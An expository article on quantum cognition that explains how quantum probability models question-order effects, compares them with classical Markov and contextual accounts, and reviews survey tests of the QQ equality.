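# Quantum cognition: what evidence would support its assumptions about the mind

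## What quantum cognition assumes, and the mathematics it uses

Quantum cognition is a research programme in psychology that models how people judge, decide, remember and combine concepts. Its models use quantum theory's rules for assigning and updating probabilities, but not its physics. Those rules alone are called quantum probability.

The programme grew out of findings that are awkward to model with ordinary probability. One of the simplest is that asking one question can change the answer to the next. *From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation I* (Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo, 2024) gives an everyday example. An adult asks a child whether she is hungry, and she says no. The adult then asks whether she would like some chocolate, and she says yes. When the adult asks again whether she is hungry, she says yes. Polls show similar shifts. *Quantum Cognition* (Pothos and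 Busemeyer, 2022) cites a Gallup survey in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when they were asked about him first, and 57% did when they were asked about Al Gore first.

The child's change of mind is only an anecdote, and it has ordinary explanations. The chocolate may have made her notice her appetite, or she may have worked out which answer would get her the chocolate. Psychologists usually explain shifts in polls in a similar way, by saying that an earlier answer brings to mind thoughts that influence the later one. Quantum cognition proposes something more exact. It assumes that the child has no settled answer before the question, and that the question produces one. Producing the answer moves her to a new state of mind, and a fixed rule uses that state to give the probability of each later answer.

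### No claim about a quantum brain

Quantum cognition is easily confused with a separate line of work, which holds that the brain is itself a quantum device. Bruza, Busemeyer and Gabora (2009) note in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Quantum Cognition* that quantum theory first entered psychology through attempts to explain consciousness with actual quantum physics. For instance, the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose looked for quantum computation in microtubules, the protein tubes inside nerve cells. Critics object that a brain is too warm and disordered for delicate quantum states to last long enough to affect thought.

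Quantum cognition does not depend on the outcome of that dispute. Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues separate the two programmes at the start of *The Potential of Using Quantum Theory to Build Models of Cognition* (2013), and Pothos and Busemeyer report that no current quantum model of cognition relies on a quantum brain. In *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?* (2013), Pothos and Busemeyer call themselves agnostic about the physics of the brain. Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues go a little further in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, a 2018 draft review, and assume "a fully classical brain" whose neurons give rise to quantum-like patterns on a larger scale.

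Mathematics developed for one subject is often used in another. Equations for particles drifting in a liquid are now used in finance and in models of reaction times, although neither involves a liquid. Similarly, poll results that fit quantum probability are not evidence about neurons, and a proof that neurons cannot sustain quantum states would not affect the psychological theory.

Because of this independence, the mathematics comes to psychology without a ready-made justification. *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition* (2015) acknowledges that researchers in the field have no shared view of how or why quantum structures should apply to human thought. Bruza and colleagues call the choice between classical and quantum probability "an empirical question", which means it depends almost entirely on experiments with people.

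### From Bohr to a research programme

Psychology once influenced quantum physics, too. Niels Bohr based his interpretation of quantum theory on complementarity, the idea that two descriptions can be mutually exclusive yet both necessary. Wang and colleagues trace the term to the psychologist William James, who used it in 1890, and say that the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin introduced Bohr to it. Bohr believed quantum ideas could help explain thinking, but Pothos and Busemeyer note in their 2013 article that he never built a formal model of it.

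Formal models began to appear in the 1990s. Aerts and Aerts (1995), in *Applications of quantum statistics in psychological studies of decision processes*, described human decisions with probabilities that break Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard foundation of classical probability. The paper grew out of work by a physics group in Brussels, which had argued that non-classical probabilities arise whenever a measurement affects its own outcome in a way that nobody can control or predict. An interview seemed to be a clear example. On this view, ordinary disturbances can produce quantum statistics, so finding such statistics in human decisions would not by itself reveal anything exotic about the mind.

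Bruza and colleagues list related papers by others, including Harald Atmanspacher in 1992, Robert Bordley in 1998 and Andrei Khrennikov in 1999. Bordley connected people's mistakes about compound probabilities to a generalised form of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. In *Weak Quantum Theory* (2002), Atmanspacher, Römer and Walach asked how much of the formalism should carry over into psychology. They preferred a weaker scheme, which keeps complementarity and entanglement but relaxes features special to physical systems, to copying the whole formalism by direct analogy with physics.

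Most later models of judgment adopted the probability rule unchanged, and Pothos and Busemeyer treat commitment to it as part of what defines the programme. Evidence that question order affects answers fits both the weaker scheme and the full one, so it cannot by itself justify the full theory's exact numerical predictions.

A community formed around a workshop at Stanford in 2007, and in 2009 the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* published a special issue on the subject, introduced by Bruza, Busemeyer and Gabora. Applications to experimental data spread after that. Busemeyer and Bruza published the field's textbook, *Quantum Models of Cognition and Decision*, in 2012 and have since expanded it in a second edition. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025), a published review with the same title as the 2018 draft, covers probability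 judgments, concepts, similarity, order effects, causal reasoning, decisions, memory and perception, and compares the quantum models in each area with rivals. In November 2025, *Preface (Part I)*, by Busemeyer, Chichilnisky and colleagues, introduced a double journal issue on quantum theory and decision making.

Researchers differ on what a quantum state describes. Most take it to describe a person's beliefs or attitudes. Aerts and colleagues, the Brussels group, take it to describe a concept, such as "pet" or "fish", and treat the person as the measuring apparatus. They concede that the difference is partly philosophical, but say their interpretation makes combined concepts easier to model. They also propose that physical particles are themselves concept-like, but the psychological models do not depend on this hypothesis about physics.

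### Two ways to assign probabilities

Classical probability begins with a set of possibilities, the sample space. Each answer to a question corresponds to a subset, and the probability of the answer is the share of the total that the subset takes up. Suppose that a hundred voters hold settled views on two questions, A and B. Thirty would say yes to both, and twenty would say no to A and yes to B. Then fifty would say yes to B, because everyone who favours B belongs to one of those two groups. The general rule is the law of total probability:

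P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not A and B)

The order of the questions doesn't matter, because the same thirty people would say yes to both whichever came first. Bayesian models of the kind that quantum models usually compete with likewise assume that answering a question reveals a person's state of mind without changing it. As Pothos and Busemeyer explain, people who only report what they already think learn nothing new from their own answer, so they have nothing to update on.

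Quantum probability replaces the set of possibilities with a space of directions. Two perpendicular lines through a point represent the answers "yes" and "no" to a question. An arrow of length one from that point, called the state vector, represents the person's present beliefs. A perpendicular from the arrow's tip to the yes line marks off a length along that line, called the arrow's projection, and the probability of "yes" is the square of that length. If the arrow makes an angle θ with the yes line, its projection there has length cos θ, so the probability of "yes" is cos² θ. Its projection onto the no line has length sin θ, so the probability of "no" is sin² θ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two add up to one, as probabilities must.

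When the arrow lies on neither line, the person is in a superposition, which means the question has no settled answer. Once the person answers, the arrow moves onto the line for that answer and regains its full length, a step physicists call collapse. A second question has its own pair of perpendicular lines in the same plane, turned by some angle from the first pair. The next projection starts from where the last answer left the arrow.

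The choice to represent answers by lines and planes leaves little alternative to squaring. Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that in three or more dimensions, any way of assigning probabilities to lines and planes that makes the probabilities of exclusive answers add up must use squared lengths, taken from a single state vector or from a mixture of several.

### A worked example

Suppose the state vector lies at 0 degrees, the line for "A yes" at 45 degrees, and the line for "B yes" at 90 degrees. Each "no" line is perpendicular to its "yes" line, so "A no" lies at 135 degrees and "B no" at 0.

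The state is 90 degrees away from "B yes". The cosine of 90 degrees is zero, so if an interviewer asks only B, the probability of yes is 0.

If the interviewer asks A first, the state is 45 degrees from each of the two A lines, so yes and no each have probability 1/2. A yes moves the state to 45 degrees, and a no moves it to 135 degrees. Both positions are 45 degrees from "B yes", so the probability of a yes to B is 1/2 in either case. The total probability of a yes to B is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, whereas nobody would have said yes to B if it had been asked first.

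With B first, the state already lies on "B no". Everyone says no, nothing moves, and A then divides people evenly. The full set of probabilities is:

| Pair of answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 1/4 | 0 |
| A yes, B no | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A no, B yes | 1/4 | 0 |
| A no, B no | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The difference between the columns is an order effect. It means that no single joint distribution describes the answers to A and B, so the two questions are incompatible.

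The law of total probability fails here by exactly one half, and the half has a definite source. Quantum theory adds lengths, which can be negative, before it squares them. Two routes lead from the starting state to "B yes". The route through "A yes" contributes a length of cos 45° × cos 45° = 1/2. The route through "A no" contributes the same length in the opposite direction, −1/2. If nobody asks A, the routes combine before squaring, and (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0. If somebody does ask, each person takes one route or the other, and the squares add: 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Pothos and Busemeyer write the general rule as

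P(B) = P(A then B) + P(not A then B) + Δ

where Δ is the interference term. In the example Δ is −1/2. With other angles it can be positive, and for compatible questions it is zero. In matrix notation, with ψ for the state and P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> for the projections onto the yes answers, the probability of "A yes, then B yes" is ‖P<sub>B</sub>P<sub>A</sub>ψ‖². Order matters because P<sub>B</sub>P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>A</sub>P<sub>B</sub> are different matrices.

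Ordinary probability can also produce all of these numbers. A classical model with four internal states, one for each answer line, could reproduce the whole table by jumping at random between states after each question, given suitable jump probabilities. This state-changing model differs from the Bayesian kind only in that answering may change the person's state. The quantum model is stricter because the angles between the lines constrain its probabilities. The angle between "A yes" and "B yes" is the same in both directions, so the chance of a yes to B just after a yes to A must equal the chance of a yes to A just after a yes to B. In the state-changing classical model, these two probabilities can be set independently.

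Published models are rarely this small. Pothos and colleagues call a two-dimensional drawing like this one a caricature. In a full model, the space may have many dimensions, the coordinates may be complex numbers, and an answer may occupy a plane or something larger instead of a line. Each of these changes helps a model fit more data but loosens some of its constraints. For example, the two chances just described need not be equal when answers occupy more than a line.

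### The five assumptions

Applied to people, the mathematics carries five assumptions about the mind:

1. Before a person meets a question, the answer may be unsettled.
2. Answering changes the person's state by projecting it onto the answer given.
3. Some questions are incompatible.
4. A state that nobody disturbs rotates over time.
5. A mental state that covers two things may not split into one state for each.

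In traditional models, as Wang and colleagues describe them, the person is in a definite state at every moment and only the modeller is unsure which. A superposition instead treats the person's answer as unsettled, not merely unknown to the modeller, which is one way to define conflict and ambivalence precisely. Superposition is relative to a question, so the person in the worked example can start out settled on B but unsettled on A. A single poll cannot detect a superposition. If half the respondents say yes, half may already have decided on yes and half on no, or all of them may have been at 45 degrees. Only further questions could distinguish the two cases.

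The assumption about answering combines a modest claim with a bold one. The modest claim, which many psychologists already hold, is that people partly construct their judgments when asked for them. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* describes such processes as ones that "create rather than record". The bold claim is projection, which puts the state exactly on the answer given, so an immediate repeat of the question must get the same answer. When a single line represents the answer, everyone who says yes to A ends up in the same state, however reluctantly they answered. Evidence that answering changes people supports the modest claim, but projection needs separate evidence.

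Pothos and Busemeyer illustrate incompatible questions with a teenager who is asked how his revision is going and then what he will do on Friday night. The first question may make him anxious enough to answer the second differently. Compatible questions do not interact in this way, and for them quantum and classical probability agree. One argument for why a mind would treat some questions as incompatible is economy. A full classical account of twenty yes-no questions has to give a probability to each of more than a million combinations of answers, whereas a single plane can represent any number of questions, each with its lines at a different angle. But certainty about one question then brings uncertainty about others. In the worked example, someone who says yes to A and then answers B has only an even chance of saying yes to A again. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light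 of quantum measurement theory* notes that people tend to repeat their answers, which counts against the economy argument.

Between questions, the state vector rotates at a rate the model specifies, without changing length. The equation for this rotation has the same form as the one Erwin Schrödinger wrote for physical systems. Suppose the state starts on "B no" and turns through 90 degrees in an hour. If nobody asks a question during that hour, it reaches "B yes" and the person is certain to say yes. If an interviewer also asks B after half an hour, the state is at 45 degrees and jumps to one of the two B lines. It then turns through another 45 degrees, and the final answer is yes with probability 1/2. In a classical model where belief moves at random and a question only reveals its position, the extra question would not change the final probabilities.

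In 1999 the Brussels group made an early use of rotation when it modelled a person thinking through the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") as a state that swings between "true" and "false". Under rotation alone the state never stops swinging, but people usually make up their minds. Pothos and colleagues therefore distinguish rotation from open-system models, in which contact with the environment lets the probabilities settle.

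The last assumption concerns compound states, such as the joint state for two yes-no judgments, one about each of two people. This state has four coordinates, for yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. If the judgments are independent, each coordinate is the product of a number for the first person and a number for the second, so the yes-yes coordinate times the no-no coordinate equals the yes-no coordinate times the no-yes one. A state that does not satisfy this equation is entangled. Pothos and colleagues give the example of judging whether two close friends, who seem very alike, both work as bank tellers. Only the yes-yes and no-no coordinates are above zero, so the state is entangled, and a judgment about one friend fixes the judgment about the other. Some researchers model combined concepts such as "stone lion" in the same way. But a classical joint distribution can also describe correlated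 answers like these. Entanglement can produce results that classical models cannot reproduce, but only across several pairs of questions, some of them incompatible, and only if the choice of question about one friend does not disturb the answer about the other.

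## What a finding must show to count as support

Almost any pattern that a quantum model can produce can also come from some classical model. Findings therefore fall into three grades of support for quantum cognition, depending on which classical models they rule out.

The weakest grade of support is prima facie, where a quantum model explains the finding and a Bayesian model does not, but other classical models still might. A simple order effect provides this grade of support. A distinctive prediction is stronger support. The quantum model implies the result before anyone has seen the data, while its rivals either imply a different result or could have fitted any result. The strongest grade is exclusion, where no classical model of a stated kind can produce the finding, whatever its parameter values.

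A finding must state which kind of classical model it rules out, because a narrow class of models is easy to exclude. Scientists who look for real quantum effects in living cells, a separate subject, face the same difficulty. In *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) ask which classical explanations remain competitive for each proposed effect. They care less about whether a quantum description exists than about whether the observations require one.

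### What answering a question does to the state

An experimenter sees questions and answers but never the mental state behind them. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, compare theories of that hidden state by writing each one as a set of instruments. An instrument is a rule for one question that gives, for every state a person might be in, the probability of each answer and the state that follows. Projection is a quantum instrument. A classical instrument gives the same information but uses a list of separate states instead of a space of directions.

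Classical instruments can easily produce order effects. One of Tull and Ozawa's examples is deterministic and has only two states, which could be the "on" and "off" of a lamp. Question A gets a yes if the lamp is on, and leaves the lamp alone. Question B also gets a yes if the lamp is on, but then flips the switch. If the lamp starts on, asking A and then B gets two yeses, whereas asking B and then A gets a yes and then a no.

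A Bayesian instrument is a classical instrument that leaves the person's state unchanged, although the answers may still involve chance. Suppose a person's state gives a 0.6 chance of a yes to A and a 0.5 chance of a yes to B. The chance of two yeses is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if A comes first and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if B does. Since order makes no difference for any one person, it makes no difference to the average over people in different states. The law of total probability also holds, because the person says yes to B with probability 0.5 after either answer to A, the same as if A had not been asked.

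A clear order effect excludes every Bayesian model, but it doesn't exclude non-quantum models in which answering a question changes the person. Most published comparisons nevertheless test projection only against Bayesian models. Tull and Ozawa explain the case for this. Each theory has a standard way to update the state, so a modeller who uses it can keep the model small by specifying only the question, without a separate rule for how answering affects the person. But if projection does better in such a comparison, the result mainly supports the modest claim that answering changes people, rather than the stronger claim that it changes them by projection.

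A recent proposal shows how easily the two claims can be confused. In *Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments*, Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez (2026) would ask people to judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and then give two of three ratings: their confidence, the likelihood that they made an error, and their feeling of knowing what they saw. If every rating has a definite value in advance, and giving one rating does not alter the others, then the average of the second rating cannot depend on which rating came before it. If it does depend on that, they would call the result "genuine non-commutativity".

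Their own illustration, though, is an ordinary classical system, a point on a sphere. Each of the three ratings measures the point's position along one axis and then turns the point 60 degrees about that axis. The same rating is 0.39 after one of the other two and 0.89 after the other, which is a large violation. Yet the point always has a definite position and moves by a fixed rule. The proposed experiment could exclude models in which ratings leave the mind undisturbed, but not classical models in which ratings change its state.

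### A classical model for any sequence of answers

Tull and Ozawa prove a much more general result. Any data from questions asked in sequence has a classical Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the question, provided later questions don't affect earlier answers. For example, if 50% of people say yes to A when B comes next, then 50% must also say yes to A when C comes next. This condition normally holds as long as participants don't know what is coming, and every model built from instruments, including quantum models, must satisfy it too.

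The construction works as follows:

1. Let each state be a history, that is, a list of the questions a person has met so far and the answers given. Everyone starts with an empty list.
2. When a new question arrives, look in the data at people with the same history, and find the share who gave each answer. Use these shares as the probabilities of moving to each longer history.
3. Let the person report the last answer on the new list.
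4. To find the probability of a whole sequence, multiply the probabilities of its steps.

Multiplying the steps always gives the observed probability of the complete sequence. The first step is P(first answer), the second is P(first two answers) divided by P(first answer), the third is P(first three answers) divided by P(first two answers), and so on, so everything cancels except the probability of the complete sequence. The condition about later questions is needed because the first step would have no single value if P(first answer) varied with what came next.

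### An example with three states

For two yes-no questions, each asked once, three states are enough: fresh, just said yes, and just said no. Suppose a survey gives these chances of a yes:

| State | Yes to A | Yes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Just said yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Just said no | 0.3 | 0.4 |

When A comes first, half the respondents say yes and move to the "just said yes" state, where B gets a yes with probability 0.9. The probability of two yeses is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. When B comes first, it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The other pairs work in the same way:

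| Pair of answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| A yes, B no | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A no, B yes | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| A no, B no | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Every row shows an order effect, and the law of total probability also fails. Respondents say yes to B with probability 0.70 when it comes first and 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 when it follows A, so the interference term is 0.05. They say yes to A with probability 0.50 when it comes first and 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65 when it follows B, so the interference term is −0.15. The model therefore produces both positive and negative interference terms using only ordinary probabilities.

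The three-state model also produces a table that no projection model can. In that table, the probability that a respondent's two answers match is 0.75 when question A comes first and 0.77 when B does. Every projection model, in any number of dimensions, makes these two probabilities equal, a constraint known as the QQ equality. A gap like this one in a large enough survey would count against projection but not against the three-state model.

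The three-state model is crude as psychology. Its "just said yes" state doesn't record which question got the yes, so a person who says yes to A and is immediately asked A again has only a 0.8 chance of repeating the answer. Tull and Ozawa fix this with a nine-state version that records each question separately as yes, no, or not yet asked. Once a person has answered a question, they give the same answer every time it is asked again, and the order effects are unchanged.

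### Labelling answers by context

Dzhafarov and Kon argue in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables* that no data could violate classical probability, though psychologists often write that order effects do. They regard it as an abstract theory like logic or set theory, with no empirical predictions of its own. Given the chances of the six faces of a die, it yields the chance of an even number, but establishing that the die is fair requires a theory about dice.

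On their account, the apparent violations come from giving two variables one name. Both the thing measured and the conditions of measurement, or context, identify a variable. In the three-state example, the answer to A when A comes first and the answer to A when it follows B are different variables, which describe different groups of respondents. Their chances of a yes are 0.50 and 0.65, and no axiom requires these to be equal. The probabilities 0.45 and 0.56 do not conflict either, because "yes to A, then yes to B" is a different event from "yes to B, then yes to A".

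An order effect can be as large as possible and still not need quantum theory to explain it. Dzhafarov and Kon show this with a deliberately silly pair of questions. Let A be "Is this the first question I am asking?" and B be "Is this the second question I am asking?" Both answers are yes when A is asked first and no when B is asked first.

The same argument applies to the law of total probability, since B on its own and B after A are also different variables. Jerome Busemeyer, a leading quantum modeller, told them in 2018 that he and his colleagues mean that the probability of an event can depend on which other events the experimenter records with it, not that the formula itself fails. On that reading, the two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics.

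The argument is sound, so an order effect should be described as contradicting classical probability only when combined with the assumption that a question's position doesn't affect its answer. That assumption comes from Bayesian models and isn't part of classical probability.

Labels explain very little, however. They allow the chance of a yes to A to rise from 0.50 to 0.65 after B, but they would equally have allowed it to fall to 0.35, so something else has to explain the number. Dzhafarov and Kon accept this and give that role to quantum probability. They regard it as a special-purpose theory, with real achievements in psychology, for calculating figures that classical probability can then describe.

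### Storing the data or predicting it

Tull and Ozawa raise a similar complaint about their own Markov construction. Their classical models "essentially encode" the data, so the models may be neither economical nor explanatory. The three-state model has six adjustable numbers. The survey also supplies six independent numbers, three for each question order, because the four probabilities in each order must add up to one. The model can therefore fit any survey of this design, so no result from one could count against it. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of answers. If an interviewer alternates between two yes-no questions until the respondent has given ten answers, the construction needs 1,023 states.

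A projection model in a plane has only two adjustable numbers for the same survey: the angle between the state and "A yes", and the angle between "A yes" and "B yes". Once two of the six facts have fixed those angles, the other four can hardly vary, so most imaginable survey results would refute the model. Tull and Ozawa conclude that if a projection model with very few parameters explained a large body of data, this would be compelling evidence for the model, even though a classical model of the same data must exist.

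This reply works against a classical model that amounts to a look-up table, but not against more economical classical models. A psychologist might suppose, for instance, that a yes to any question raises the chance of a yes to the next by a fixed amount. That assumption adds only one parameter and rules out many possible results. A quantum model's success counts as a distinctive prediction only if economical classical models get the result wrong or need extra assumptions to fit it. Statistics that penalise a model for extra parameters can help with the comparison, but only if the researcher has included the right rivals.

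Ruling out classical models requires a different sort of experiment, since the theorem covers any sequence of questions that meets its condition, even one spread out over time. Researchers have proposed a "temporal Bell inequality" as a test for quantum change between judgments, but Tull and Ozawa show that classical models in which questions change the state can violate it as well. The inequality's proof assumes that questions leave the state undisturbed, and the proof would hold even if nothing happened between questions. Tull and Ozawa see more promise in pairs of judgments that a person makes together about separate things. Bell inequalities limit the correlations that a classical model can produce if each judgment draws on its own part of the state and the choice of one question doesn't affect the answer to the other.

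Each of the five assumptions about the mind has a pattern that would support it, and a classical rival that might account for the same pattern or much of it:

| Assumption | Pattern that would support it | Main classical rival |
|---|---|---|
| Answers may be unsettled before the question | Settling A first changes the probability of B by an amount the model fixes in advance. In an extreme case, fewer people choose B while A is unknown than after either outcome of A | Settling A moves people to a new state, as in the three-state model |
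| Answering projects the state onto the answer | People repeat an answer when the same question comes again at once. If a single line represents the answer, everyone who gave it then has the same chances on the next question | People remember their answers and try to stay consistent |
| Some questions are incompatible | Order effects occur but obey the QQ equality. If single lines represent the answers, a yes to B after a yes to A is as likely as a yes to A after a yes to B | An earlier answer brings to mind thoughts that influence the later one |
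| An undisturbed state rotates | Probabilities swing back and forth over time, and an extra question midway changes later answers | Belief moves at random, and answering a question shifts it |
| A state covering two things may not split | Answers to several pairs of questions violate a Bell inequality while no-signalling holds | An ordinary joint distribution links the answers, or one question directly influences the answer to the other |

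## Question order effects and the QQ equality

Pollsters have long known that the order of two questions can change the answers, which makes incompatibility the easiest of the five assumptions to test on existing data. In the Clinton and Gore survey mentioned earlier, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans in September 1997 whether each man was honest and trustworthy. Half heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. The poll appears in Moore's 2002 review of order effects, and *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) uses it as the main example.

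When asked about Clinton first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% said yes for Gore. When asked about Gore first, 68% said yes for Gore and 57% said yes for Clinton. Gore therefore led by 18 points in the ratings given first and by 3 points in the ratings given second. According to Moore, people see the two men as alike, so they bring the second rating closer to the first.

The yes rates alone do not show how individuals combined their answers. The joint answers do, once the 62 people in each half who gave neither a yes nor a no are left out:

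| Pair of answers | Clinton first | Gore first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton yes, Gore yes | 49.0% | 56.3% | +7.3 |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 4.5% | 2.6% | −1.9 |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 17.7% | 19.9% | +2.2 |
| Clinton no, Gore no | 28.9% | 21.3% | −7.6 |

When the Gore question comes first, the share of people answering yes to both questions rises by about as much as the share answering no to both falls. The changes in the two mixed rows also nearly cancel. In projection models, the changes within each pair must cancel exactly, apart from sampling error. This is called the QQ equality ("QQ" stands for "quantum question").

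### Four kinds of order effect

Moore sorted order effects into four kinds by comparing a question's yes rate in first place with its yes rate in second place. These are the rates among people who answered yes or no to both questions:

| Kind | Poll | First place → second place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Are Clinton and Gore honest? (1997) | Clinton 53.5% → 58.8%; Gore 76.2% → 66.7% | The rates move closer |
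| Contrast | Are the Republicans Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest? (1995) | Gingrich 47.6% → 40.9%; Dole 68.7% → 71.4% | The rates move apart |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people, and do many black people dislike white people? (1996) | White hostility 41.6% → 53.9%; black hostility 46.1% → 56.0% | Both rise |
| Subtractive | Should the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for the Hall of Fame? (1999) | Rose 66.2% → 53.9%; Jackson 48.3% → 35.6% | Both fall |

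A projection model can produce all four patterns. In Wang and Busemeyer's version, the change in Clinton's yes rate when he moves to second place is

2 × P(Gore yes, then Clinton yes) − 2h × √(P(Clinton yes) × P(Gore yes))

where the two probabilities under the square root come from people who heard that question first. The number h lies between −1 and 1 and measures how similar the two "yes" projections of the state are. A low h makes yes rates rise in second place, and a high h makes them fall.

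Wang and Busemeyer estimate h from the same poll answers that it helps to explain, so the model does not predict that Clinton and Gore will show consistency while Gingrich and Dole show contrast. It does predict that h is the same in the formulas for Clinton and Gore, and the poll gives 0.840 from one and 0.842 from the other. This agreement is the QQ equality in another form.

### Deriving the equality

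The derivation is short. Let A and B be the projections onto "yes" for the two questions, so 1 − A and 1 − B are the projections onto "no". Projecting twice onto the same answer is the same as projecting once, so A² = A.

The probability of a yes to A and then a yes to B is ‖BAψ‖², which equals ψ · (ABAψ). The matrix ABA therefore gives the probability of two yeses for any state ψ. In the same way, (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) gives the probability of two noes. The probability that the answers match comes from their sum:

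ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A)

= ABA + (1 − A) − (1 − A)B(1 − A)

= ABA + 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA

= 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves the last line unchanged, so the chance of matching answers is the same in both orders. This holds for any state, any angles and any number of dimensions. It also holds for a mixed population, because if the two chances are equal for each person, their averages are equal too.

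Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* gives the equality in this form, for matching answers, because it makes the symmetry easy to see. Wang and Busemeyer write it for mixed answers, which is equivalent because every pair of answers is either matching or mixed. They add that Niestegge had found the same relation in 2008 while studying the axioms of quantum theory, not surveys.

In the earlier worked example, with lines at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, matching answers have probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 when A comes first and 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 when B does. The order effect is large, but the equality holds. The invented three-state model breaks the equality, because its totals for the two orders are 0.75 and 0.77.

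### Six data sets and one exception

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on Moore's four polls and two experiments of their own. One experiment repeated the racial-hostility questions, and the other asked about support for affirmative action for racial minorities and for women. For each data set, they divided the gap between the two orders by its standard error to get a z-score. If the equality is true, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction occurs about 5% of the time.

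| Data set | People | Matching, first order | Matching, reverse order | Gap in points | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | 879 | 77.9% | 77.6% | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Gingrich and Dole | 814 | 59.7% | 59.4% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Racial hostility, poll | 945 | 82.1% | 80.2% | 1.9 | 0.74 |
| Rose and Jackson | 968 | 65.8% | 81.0% | 15.1 | 5.30 |
| Racial hostility, experiment | 224 | 64.7% | 72.2% | 7.6 | 1.22 |
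| Affirmative action, experiment | 224 | 79.7% | 84.0% | 4.3 | 0.83 |

The racial-hostility poll is an especially good test because question order had such a large effect. The share of people who saw widespread hostility among white people but not among black people rose from 1.7% when the question about white people came first to 13.8% when it came second. The share who saw the reverse fell from 16.1% to 6.0%, so the two shifts nearly cancelled.

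The Rose and Jackson poll clearly violates the equality. Wang and Busemeyer set it aside because Gallup's interviewers reminded people, before each question, why the player was ineligible. Rose was charged with gambling on baseball, and Jackson with taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. People therefore learned something new between their first answer and the second question, but the derivation assumes that only the first answer changes their state.

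This is a reasonable ground for an exception, and it comes from the theory. But Moore had published the poll eleven years earlier, so the result was already known when the exception was made. A better test would be to drop the reminders from this pair of questions, or add similar ones to the Clinton and Gore pair, and see whether the gap disappears in the first case or appears in the second.

The two experiments passed with much larger gaps than the polls did, because they had far fewer participants. In the racial-hostility experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 20 points, so the experiment could not have ruled out a violation as big as the one in the Rose and Jackson poll.

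### Seventy national surveys

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then reported a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. They examined 70 national surveys in the United States, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and the two laboratory experiments, and found strong support for the equality.

Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, list the 70 surveys in these data. The Pew Research Center ran 66 of them between 2001 and 2011. The other four are Gallup surveys: three from Moore's review, which leave out the one about Rose and Jackson, and an older one about abortion. In 26 of the surveys, people said whether they approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. In another 15, they rated Republican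 and Democratic leaders in Congress. So 41 of the 70 surveys ask one of the same two pairs of questions, which makes the evidence less varied than it would be if each survey covered a different topic.

Asking about a president first can considerably change how satisfied people say they are with the country. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the country when asked just after a question about George W. Bush, compared with 78% without that question.

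Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?*, plot the 70 surveys. One axis shows how much the share answering "yes to A, no to B" changes with question order, and the other shows the same for "no to A, yes to B". The equality requires every point to lie on a line through the origin with a slope of −1. The points lie close to this line, and the correlation between the two changes is −0.82.

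That correlation is impressive, although some negative correlation is expected because the changes in the four pairs of answers always add up to zero. If the changes otherwise varied freely and by similar amounts, any two would have a correlation of about −0.33. The observed correlation is far stronger, and sampling error probably explains some of its distance from −1.

### What a passed test leaves open

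Finding no significant gap does not show that the gap is zero. If a quarter of respondents give mixed answers, the margin of error is about seven percentage points for a survey of 651 people and about three for one of 3,006. The three-state model violates the equality by two points. A single survey would need more than 14,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, so most of these surveys would have found no significant gap even if the three-state model were correct.

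Seventy surveys together test the equality more strongly than any one of them. If the equality usually failed by several points, far more than one survey in twenty would show a significant gap. Small failures in directions that vary between surveys are harder to rule out. A researcher could check for them by setting in advance the largest gap that would still count as agreement, then testing whether the true gap is smaller.

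The equality also holds trivially wherever order has no effect. If each pair of answers is equally common in both orders, the total for matching answers is also the same in both, and every Bayesian model satisfies the equality. Even many surveys with weak order effects therefore provide little evidence about projection.

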